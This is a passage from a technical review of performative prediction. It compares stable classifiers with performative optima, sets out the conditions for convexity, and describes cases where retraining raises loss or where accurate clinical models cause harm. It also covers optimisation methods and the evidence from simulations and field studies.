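Adding z²/2 to this loss turns it into half the squared error, (z − θ)²/2. Retraining still takes exactly the same path to 0, because a term that depends only on the data doesn't change which model fits the current data best. But the performative risk is now about 0.03θ², so 0 is the best point instead of the worst. The retraining path therefore can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

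*Outside the Echo Chamber* also gives an example where every model is stable. The outcome is random, with an average equal to the prediction and a spread proportional to it. Every positive prediction is right on average, so retraining never changes it, but the performative risk grows with the square of the prediction. The paper compares this to telling a pupil she will probably do badly in an exam, which may discourage her from studying. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, explains that such failures led researchers to search for performative optima directly.

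### When the performative risk is convex

An institution can look for the optimum by moving downhill on the performative risk, but this is only sure to work if that risk has no misleading local minima. Convexity rules them out. *Outside the Echo Chamber* proves that the performative risk is convex if

ε ≤ γ/(2β)

and a condition called mixture dominance holds. In terms of the influence ratio, the limit is ρ ≤ 1/2, whereas retraining converges for any ρ below 1. Between the two limits, retraining can converge to the worst point, as it does above with ρ = 0.75.

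The factor of 2 appears because θ has two roles in PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ). With a single parameter, the curvature of PR is the sum of three parts. The curvature in the second argument, the classifier being evaluated, is at least γ. The curvature in the first argument, the classifier that produces the data, is at least zero under mixture dominance. The interaction between the two arguments counts twice and contributes at least −2εβ, so the total is at least γ − 2εβ.

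Mixture dominance requires that for any classifiers θ, θ′ and φ, and any weight a between 0 and 1,

DPR(aθ + (1 − a)θ′, φ) ≤ a·DPR(θ, φ) + (1 − a)·DPR(θ′, φ).

In words, any fixed classifier must do at least as well on the data from a blend of two models as on a pool of the two models' own data. This holds for every loss if the outcome is yes or no and its probability is linear in θ. It also holds if applicants shift their features from x to x − εθ and the loss is convex in the features. It fails in the alternating example, where the outcome jumps from 1 to 0 at a prediction of 1/2. Blending 0.4 and 0.6 equally gives 0.5, which always produces the outcome 0. A classifier that predicts 1 is always wrong on those data but right half the time on the pool.

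For some kinds of response, the performative risk is convex however strong the feedback is. In one example from the same paper, a forecast of a large margin in an election keeps some voters at home, which moves the average margin in proportion to the model's parameters. The performative risk under squared error is then convex. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (Cyffers, Pydi and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for classifiers that make rejected people change their features. It restricts the direction of the change instead of its size, requiring that deploying a more accurate model make classification harder.

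### When retraining is worse than doing nothing

Even if the performative risk is convex and retraining converges, the original model may perform better once deployed than the stable one. Suppose a platform predicts how many hours people will watch a channel. Half of the viewers watch 0.5 hours whatever the platform predicts. The other half watch 0.5 + θ hours when it predicts θ, because the platform promotes the channel more when it expects more viewing. In the original data θ is 0, so everyone watches 0.5 hours and the original-data optimum is θ_SL = 0.5.

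Under squared error, the performative risk is

PR(θ) = ½(0.5 − θ)² + ½(0.5)².

The first term comes from the viewers who don't respond to the prediction, and it is zero at 0.5. The second term comes from those who do respond. They always watch half an hour more than predicted, so the error for them is the same whatever the prediction. The original-data optimum, 0.5, is therefore also the performative optimum, with a loss of 0.125.

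A platform that retrains will abandon it. The average viewing time is 0.5 + θ/2, so ρ is 0.5 and retraining converges to 1.

| Deployed prediction | Loss in use | Best fit to the resulting data | Loss of that fit on those data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.063 |
| 0.75 | 0.156 | 0.875 | 0.141 |
| 0.875 | 0.195 | 0.9375 | 0.191 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 1 | 0.250 |

Each new model has a lower loss on the current data but a higher loss once the platform deploys it. At the stable prediction of 1, the loss after deployment has doubled, and the loss on the original data has risen from 0 to 0.25.

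Retraining still increases the loss when feedback is weaker, but by less. If only 10 percent of viewers respond, the classifier that is best on the original data is still the performative optimum, with a loss of 0.025, and retraining raises the loss to 0.028.

For a single prediction under squared error, the deployed loss is the variance of the outcomes plus the square of the prediction's average error. Retraining removes the average error but does not control the variance. In this example, going from 0.5 to 1 removes a squared error of 0.0625 but raises the variance from 0.0625 to 0.25. Retraining lowers the loss only when any increase in variance is smaller than the squared error it removes.

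An institution with little influence has little to gain or lose by this choice. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner prove that a model trained on existing data satisfies

PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4L_zP

where P is the firm's performative power. No stable classifier can beat the performative optimum, so none can beat the original model by more than 4L_zP either.

### Lower loss through steering

The reason to deploy the performative optimum is that no other classifier has a lower loss once deployed. But it may achieve this low loss by making people more predictable, which isn't always good for them.

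*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) calculates this effect for a single yes-or-no outcome. One motivating case is the placebo effect, where predicting that a drug will work makes it work better. In one instance of the model, the drug helps a share 0.36 + 0.4q of patients when the published prediction is q. The stable prediction is 60 percent, and 60 percent of patients improve. The performative optimum is to predict 80 percent, after which 68 percent improve. That prediction is 12 percentage points too high, but the squared loss falls from 0.240 to 0.232 because the outcome is less uncertain.

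These patients benefit from the exaggeration. But suppose the share who improve is 0.24 + 0.4q, so that the stable prediction is 40 percent. The optimal prediction is then 20 percent, and only 32 percent improve. The loss falls by the same amount as before. In both cases, the optimal prediction moves the share who improve further from 50 percent. If each percentage point added to the prediction raises that share by half a point or more, the optimum is to predict 0 or 100 percent.

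Tsoy and colleagues find that, when feedback is negative, a forecaster who publishes the latest observed rate has a larger error and shifts the outcome more than one who minimises performative risk. The first forecaster has not yet reached a stable prediction, which would have no average error.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner are concerned with firms that have enough power to steer people's behavior on a large scale. A video platform could reward creators for making similar videos, which would make the videos' popularity easier to predict. It could also recommend addictive videos to keep people watching.

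Competition weakens the incentive to steer the population. In the model in *Performative Power*, C firms share a population equally, and each chooses its predictor to minimise its own loss after deployment. Each firm's predictor affects only 1/C of the people, so as C grows, a firm gains less from steering and does best to fit the data as they are. The equilibrium between the firms then approaches a stable point of the distribution map that a monopolist would face. If the firms colluded, they would choose the monopolist's performative optimum. In the example with PR(θ) = −0.25θ², four competing firms are enough to make 0 the only equilibrium, although they would all have a lower loss at 1 or −1.

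Stability has two advantages. An institution can pursue it by retraining alone, and Hardt shows that retraining can work even under strong feedback with a suitable penalty or rescaling. A stable prediction is also the best fit to the outcomes that follow it. A doctor who reads a stable prediction of 60 percent can expect 60 percent of such patients to improve, whereas the performative optimum of 80 percent would mislead her. This matters most when people use the number itself to make decisions.

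### Accurate predictions that harm people

Predictions that match the outcomes can still do harm if the decisions based on them cause those outcomes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

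To illustrate the effect of retraining with invented numbers, suppose the centre has equally many patients with slow-growing and fast-growing tumours. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 percent survive six months with radiotherapy and 55 percent without it. For fast-growing tumours, the figures are 40 and 20 percent. The centre used to treat everyone, so its model correctly predicts 60 percent survival for the first group and 40 percent for the second. The centre now treats only patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 50 percent, so survival among patients with fast-growing tumours falls to 20 percent.

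The model has improved by the usual measure, AUC, which rises from 0.60 to 0.71. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting half. Retraining changes the predictions to 60 and 20 percent but leaves the treatment decisions the same, so the new model is stable. Its predictions match the observed survival rates exactly, yet overall survival has fallen from 50 to 40 percent.

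Aiming for the performative optimum wouldn't prevent this. If the cutoff for treatment were 30 percent instead of 50, the original model would be stable and everyone would still get radiotherapy. But the performative optimum would predict 20 percent for the second group. This prediction would stop their treatment and so come true, lowering the average squared error from 0.24 to 0.20.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this pattern is common in a simple setting, where a single yes-or-no feature describes each patient and doctors previously treated everyone or no one. If the treatment helps both groups and doctors now give it only to patients with good predicted outcomes, the AUC can't fall after deployment, however inaccurate the model was before. The new policy helps patients if doctors previously treated no one, but harms them if doctors previously treated everyone. In simulations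 with moderate treatment effects, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1.

The reverse mistake is to withdraw a beneficial model because its AUC has fallen. For example, an alarm's AUC can fall because the alarm prevents the outcomes it predicts.

Their second theorem concerns calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates. If doctors use a model to decide which patients to treat, it can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if, for every type of patient, it either leaves the treatment unchanged or changes a treatment that has no effect. So if a clinical model perfectly fits both the original data and the data collected after deployment, using it made no difference to patients' outcomes.

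*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives an example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital might reasonably decide not to offer ECMO to patients with less than a 10 percent chance of survival. If a model predicts that stem-cell transplant recipients fall below that threshold, they stop getting ECMO and their survival may get worse. ECMO may meanwhile improve enough to help them, but the hospital wouldn't find out because it no longer uses it on these patients.

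*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* raises the same concern about systems that learn from the results of their own decisions. If doctors withdraw treatment because a system judged it futile, the patient's death then seems to confirm that judgement. The paper suggests giving such outcomes less weight in training and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor predicted outcome.

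Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which caregivers get access to the model and comparing how their patients fare. This measures the benefit to patients directly, whereas guidance from US and European medicines regulators focuses mostly on monitoring predictive performance.

An institution can also include people's outcomes in its loss. For example, a lender could add a penalty for a high average default rate. *Outside the Echo Chamber* points out that this changes the performative optimum but not the stable classifiers, because the penalty depends only on the data, which retraining treats as fixed. This is probably the strongest argument for optimising directly, since an institution that wants to steer people towards good outcomes has to take its own influence into account.

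### How to look for the optimum

The slope of the performative risk has two parts. One is the slope of the loss on the current data, which ordinary training uses. The other is how the loss changes as the classifier shifts the data, and estimating it requires information about the distribution map.

A simple pricing problem shows what happens without the second part. Suppose a seller who charges a price θ sells 100 − 2θ units, and the loss is the negative of revenue. The performative optimum is a price of 25, which brings in 1,250. A seller who retrains treats current sales as fixed, so as long as anyone is buying, they choose the highest permitted price. If that cap is below 50, they stay at the cap. Otherwise, the only price they have no reason to change is 50, at which nobody buys anything. Cyffers, Pydi and colleagues use this kind of problem to show that the performative risk can be easy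 to minimise even when retraining diverges.

Derivative-free methods need the least information. The institution deploys slightly different versions of its model, compares their losses and adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. This finds the optimum if the performative risk is convex, but slowly. The number of cases needed to get within Δ of the lowest loss is roughly proportional to d²/Δ², where d is the number of parameters.

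If the institution knows the general form of the response, it can estimate the map first. *Outside the Echo Chamber* does this for data of the form z = z₀ + Mθ, where z₀ is a case as it would be without the model's influence and M is an unknown matrix. The institution deploys random models and estimates M by regressing the data on the models' parameters. It then deploys θ = 0 to collect examples of z₀, and uses these examples and the estimate of M to simulate and minimise the performative risk. If the data have about as many dimensions as the model, this takes a number of cases proportional to d/Δ. With d = 10 and Δ = 0.01, that is 1,000 cases instead of a million, ignoring constants.

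The assumed form of the map may be wrong. Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish the resulting misspecification error, which more data doesn't reduce, from the error due to limited data. They describe a method by Xue and Sun that minimises the loss under the worst map within some distance of the estimated one.

Cyffers, Pydi and colleagues assume that the institution knows how people's data move but not how the data are distributed. If the data shift by Mθ, the missing part of the slope is Mᵀ times the average slope of the loss with respect to the data, which the institution can estimate from current cases. An older method needs a formula for the whole distribution, and in their Gaussian example the variance of its estimate grows with the square of the number of dimensions.

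If the performative risk isn't convex, the institution has to search more widely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an approach based on bandit problems, in which a player learns which of many options is best by trying them. After deploying θ, the institution can compute the loss of any other model θ′ on the resulting data. The performative risk of θ′ differs from that loss by at most L_zε‖θ − θ′‖. If the lowest risk this bound allows for θ′ is above the risk of a model already deployed, the institution can rule out θ′ without deploying it. To do this, the institution must know an upper limit on ε, and models far from any deployed one remain hard to rule out.

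### What the original data can reveal

The original data are enough to find the performative optimum if the institution already knows how people respond to each prediction. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, study yes-or-no predictions that change the chance of the outcome in a linear way. If a case originally has probability p of a positive outcome, its probability becomes

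- a₁p + a₂ if the classifier predicts yes, and
- a₃p + a₄ if it predicts no.

The chance of an error after deployment is then 1 − a₂ − a₁p for a "yes" and a₃p + a₄ for a "no". Both are linear in p, so the institution can replace p with the recorded outcome, 1 or 0, and average over the original cases to get an unbiased estimate of the performative risk of any classifier, even one nobody has deployed. Kirev and colleagues prove that if the institution can find a nearly optimal classifier for the original distribution from enough original data, it can also use such data to find one for deployment. They extend the analysis to responses that the institution knows only approximately.

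In their placebo example, telling patients that their disease will progress makes progression more likely, while good news has no effect. Suppose bad news moves each patient's risk halfway to 100 percent. It then raises a patient's risk from 40 to 70 percent. For this patient, predicting progression is wrong 30 percent of the time and predicting remission is wrong 40 percent of the time, so the performative optimum predicts progression. It does the same for everyone whose original risk is above one third. Predicting remission for this patient is also stable, and it leaves the risk at 40 percent.

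If the population could respond to a classifier in any way, no amount of original data is enough to find the performative optimum, because two populations can have identical original data and respond in opposite ways. In the coin example, the performative optimum depends on b, which has no effect on the original data.

Data from a single deployed model may not reveal the response either. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that if the model gives everyone with the same features the same prediction, the institution can't use its records to separate the effect of the prediction from that of the features. To do so, it has to vary its predictions for similar people or know something about the response from another source.

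## How large are the gaps in simulations and in real deployments?

No one seems to have published a measurement, from a real deployment, of how much worse a stable classifier does on the original data than the best classifier for that data. A simulation could measure this easily because the original data is available. But most simulation studies report only whether retraining converges and how high the loss is after deployment. An exception is the analysis of penalties by Cyffers and colleagues, who evaluate retraining's fixed point on the original distribution. Field studies have mostly examined whether predictions change outcomes at all.

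### Credit scoring with logistic regression

Many experiments in the field build on a simulation by Perdomo and colleagues. They took 18,357 loan records from *Give Me Some Credit*, a public Kaggle dataset, and chose them so that about 45 percent of the borrowers had defaulted. Each record has ten features, rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Applicants can alter three of them: how much of their available credit they use, and how many open credit lines and real estate loans they have. The bank fits a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Applicants respond by changing these three features from x to x − εθ, and their outcomes stay the same.

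Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was too large. The contraction theorem covered only the run with ε = 0.01, and the theorem for gradient steps covered none of the runs. At ε = 0.01, applicants change a feature with a weight of 1 by only a hundredth of a standard deviation. Perdomo and colleagues also follow one run round by round at ε = 80, where applicants change a feature with a weight of only 0.05 by four standard deviations.

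A second version has two features, both alterable, so the performative risk forms a surface over the two weights. Retraining starts at the original-data optimum. With a small ε it moves to a stable point close to the performative optimum, and with a large ε it swings back and forth without settling. The surface shows only the loss after deployment, so it doesn't show how well the stable classifier does on the original data.

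That loss is easy to calculate for a slightly different model with an unpenalized intercept. Every applicant moves by the same amount, so the best fit to the new data keeps the old weights and only raises the intercept. Retraining from the original-data optimum therefore converges after one round for any ε. The stable model adds ε‖w‖² to everyone's log-odds of default, where w is the vector of weights on the alterable features.

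If this addition is 0.5, the stable model predicts a 62 percent risk on the original data for applicants whose true risk is 50 percent, and the average logarithmic loss for them rises from 0.693 to 0.724. In the simulation, the penalty applies to every parameter, so the model can't compensate for the response this way. The divergence at large ε therefore depends on both this modelling choice and how strongly people react.

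### Credit scoring with a neural network

Mofakhami and colleagues ran the credit simulation using a neural network with one hidden layer of six units. They used the resample-if-rejected response, in which rejected applicants redraw their alterable features. Here δ is the lowest possible probability of rejection, so a smaller δ gives the model more influence.

| δ | Range of rejection probabilities | Ratio in the theorem for networks | Does the theorem guarantee that retraining settles near a stable model? |
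|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90–100% | 0.22 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 70–100% | 0.86 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 40–100% | 3 | No |
| 0.1 | 10–100% | 18 | No |

Mofakhami and colleagues expected convergence at 0.9 and 0.7, and they report that the results matched. They made no firm prediction for 0.4 and 0.1, where influence is strong, so those runs couldn't have contradicted the theory. Networks with 8, 16 and 32 hidden units also converged at 0.9 and 0.7.

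The losses at different values of δ are hard to compare because the simulation codes a default as 1 − δ, the network's highest possible output, instead of 1. With equal numbers of defaulters and repayers, the best constant prediction has a loss of about 0.001 at δ = 0.9 and 0.101 at δ = 0.1. The coding alone makes the second loss 81 times as large, even if no one responds to the classifier.

### Risk for every pairing of models

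Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Decoupled Risk Landscape in Performative Prediction*, plot the decoupled performative risk over pairs of models. One axis is the deployed model and the other is the model being evaluated, so the diagonal, where the two are the same, shows the performative risk. Training changes only the model being evaluated, which moves the institution off the diagonal, and deploying the newly trained model moves it back.

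If deploying θ = 0 leaves the data unchanged, the line where the deployed model is 0 shows every model's risk on the original data. One such plot can then show all three comparisons between the stable classifier and the best classifier on the original data.

Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues don't report those comparisons, but one of their examples is simple enough to calculate. The loss is zθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and z comes from a mixture of two normal distributions whose means depend on the deployed model. Their settings give z an average of 0.25 + 0.35θ, if a constant that they list twice is meant to be the second slope. In the table, the original data are the data at θ = 0. The loss can be negative, so only differences between losses matter.

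| Model | θ | Loss on the original data | Loss after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original-data optimum | −1 | −0.250 | 0.100 |
| Stable model | −0.714 | −0.179 | 0 |
| Performative optimum | −0.357 | −0.089 | −0.045 |

The stable model's loss is 0.071 higher than the original-data optimum's on the original data, but 0.100 lower after deployment. In the plotted run, repeated gradient descent passes the performative optimum and continues to the stable point, where the loss is higher. Full retraining never converges, as in the earlier example with a linear loss.

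The credit experiment uses 120,000 samples, a network with 100 hidden units and ε = 10, and lets applicants alter every feature. The plotted surface is much rougher, and the performative risk is no longer convex. Over ten runs, gradient descent that accounted for the population's response had a lower average loss and higher accuracy after deployment than repeated gradient descent, which ignores the response. The plot covers only a short range on either side of one model, in a random direction, so it may not include the original data.

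### Prediction ranges calibrated on old data

Conformal prediction gives a range of outcomes instead of a single number. It uses past errors to set the width, so that a chosen share of ranges, such as 90 percent, contain the true outcome. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, tested this on the credit data with increasingly strong manipulation. Ranges calibrated on unmanipulated data contained the outcome much less than 90 percent of the time once retraining had settled. When they retrained first and then calibrated on fresh data, coverage stayed close to 90 percent, but strong manipulation made the ranges much wider.

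This experiment fits a method to the original data and tests it on the stable model's data. The reverse test is possible in one of the paper's synthetic examples, where the outcome is normally distributed with mean 0.3 + bθ and variance 1. With b = 0.7, the best model for the original data predicts 0.3 and the stable model predicts 1. The stable model's 90 percent range, 1 ± 1.645, contains only 82 percent of the original outcomes, and its mean squared error on them is 1.49, compared with 1 for the best model.

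The old range, 0.3 ± 1.645, also contains 82 percent of outcomes on the stable model's data. But those data arise when the stable model is deployed. Deploying the original-data optimum instead would raise the average outcome only to 0.51, and the old range would still contain 89 percent of outcomes. A test on the stable model's data can therefore make the original-data optimum look worse than it would be in use.

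Calibration also requires more cases when feedback is stronger. Mahrous and Di Pietro looked for the smallest sample that brought the coverage shortfall below two percentage points, and fitted the formula 107/(1 − b)² + 97 to the results. The formula gives about 200 cases without feedback and about 1,300 at b = 0.7.

### How far the first fit is from the stable model

In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) measure the distance between models relative to sampling error. They fit a model to the data from a first deployment, draw a 95 percent confidence region around it, and count how often the region contains the stable model. If the first fit and the stable model were the same, the region would contain the stable model about 95 percent of the time.

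One of their simulations uses data on a programme that teaches pupils that ability grows with effort. Pupils with a low predicted chance of reaching a target score are more likely to get the programme. A neural network fitted to the real data supplies each pupil's chance of success with and without it. Each round has 2,000 pupils. The region contained the stable model in 80 percent of 10,000 runs, so the two models differed, but not by much more than the sampling error. In a synthetic example with much stronger feedback, the region contained the stable model only 4 percent of the time.

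A small change in the deployed model changes the next one by an estimated 0.13 times as much in the school simulation and 0.57 times as much in the synthetic example. At 0.13, each round of retraining removes about 87% of the remaining distance to the stable model, which helps explain why the first fit is already close.

Another experiment trained a router to send each question to a fast or a slow mode of a small language model. The router drew five answers, and the mode that produced the best one became its next training label, so the router influenced its own training data. The region contained the stable router 85 percent of the time. The stable router chose the slow mode for 53 percent of questions, compared with 50 percent at the start. The average score, which rewards correct answers and subtracts a small penalty for length, rose from 0.483 to 0.500. Because the router started from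 an even split rather than the original-data optimum, this gain doesn't measure the gap between that optimum and the stable router.

### Evidence from the field

The jump in graduation rates that Farina and Perdomo cite comes from a system that Wisconsin's public schools use to flag pupils at risk of not graduating. Researchers could estimate its effect without running an experiment by comparing the graduation rates of pupils just on either side of the cutoff, who are nearly alike except for the flag. The original study, *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2025), is more cautious. It estimates that the system may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but it can't rule out that there was no benefit.

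A jump at the cutoff would be evidence about the distribution map, but it wouldn't show whether retraining the system leads to a stable classifier, or how well such a classifier would perform on data from before the system existed.

In *An Engine Not a Camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) estimated a search engine's performative power, its ability to move traffic by changing the order of results. Participants installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and the researchers measured which results they clicked. This too is evidence about the distribution map, but the researchers didn't retrain a ranking model on the altered clicks, so there is no stable model to compare with an original one.

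In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose a general test for whether predictions affect outcomes. An institution randomly assigns each person a prediction of 0 or 1, so that predictions don't depend on features, and then compares outcomes between the two groups.

If the outcome rates in the two groups are α₀ and α₁, their estimate of the number of people needed in each group is

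N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

for a test at the 5 percent level. In the opening bank example, raising a prediction from 10 to 20 percent raises the default rate from 12 to 14 percent. Applied to those two predictions, the formula gives about 2,200 applicants per group. But it sets the typical test result exactly at the threshold for significance, so a test of this size would miss the effect about half the time. An 80 percent chance of detecting it takes about twice as many applicants.

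Gower-Winter and Krempl's real data come from a fashion website that randomly placed recommended items on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. They treat the placement as the prediction and a click as the outcome. They found an effect in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was tiny, and with samples of 100,000 the test detected it only 52 percent of the time. Since a placement isn't a forecast, this is at best indirect evidence about predictions.

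The test compares overall averages, so it can miss effects that cancel out. If an alert helps half of all patients and harms the other half equally, the average outcome is the same with or without the alert. A positive result shows that the distribution map isn't constant, which is necessary for a gap, but it doesn't show how large any gap is.

### Measuring the gap in a system already in use

A bank that has used classifiers for ten years has no recent records of people unaffected by them. Its last such records may be ten years old, and wages, prices and the law have changed since. If its current model does badly on those records, the bank can't tell how much of the error comes from its own influence on borrowers and how much from other causes. Refitting a model to the old records doesn't solve this, because it gives the best classifier for the population as it was then.

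The bank could instead choose a random group of applicants, not use the classifier on them, and charge them all the ordinary interest rate. Their features and outcomes would show what the population looks like today without the classifier. The bank could fit θ_SL to one part of this group and compare it with the stable classifier on the rest. To compare the two after deployment, it would need to apply θ_SL to another random group and the stable classifier to other applicants.

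The coin example shows roughly how many applicants a bank would need to detect these gaps. With μ = 0.2 and b = 0.2, the stable classifier's squared error on the original data is 0.0025 higher than that of θ_SL. About 2,600 withheld applicants, in addition to those used for fitting, would give an 80 percent chance of detecting this. After deployment, the stable classifier's advantage is larger, 0.0065, but detecting it takes about 14,400 applicants in each group. More are needed because each model is deployed on different people, whereas the bank can score both models on the same withheld applicants, which cancels most of the randomness in their outcomes.

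Withholding the classifier from some people works best when it affects people only through the decisions made about them. If applicants have changed their payment habits because they know how the bank scores people, those in the group without the classifier have changed theirs too. The bank would then have to withhold the classifier from whole regions, tell people there that it isn't in use, and wait for their habits to change back. That requires many regions, since borrowers in the same region tend to do well or badly together.

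The bank must also lend to applicants in the withheld group whom it would normally reject, or at least to a random sample of them, to see whether they repay. Some of those loans will fail, and the results may take years. In a hospital, withholding an effective alarm could lead to deaths, so the method is hard to justify once there is good evidence that the alarm works. The best time to set up a withheld group is therefore at the first deployment, when nobody yet knows whether the classifier helps and the original data are still recent.
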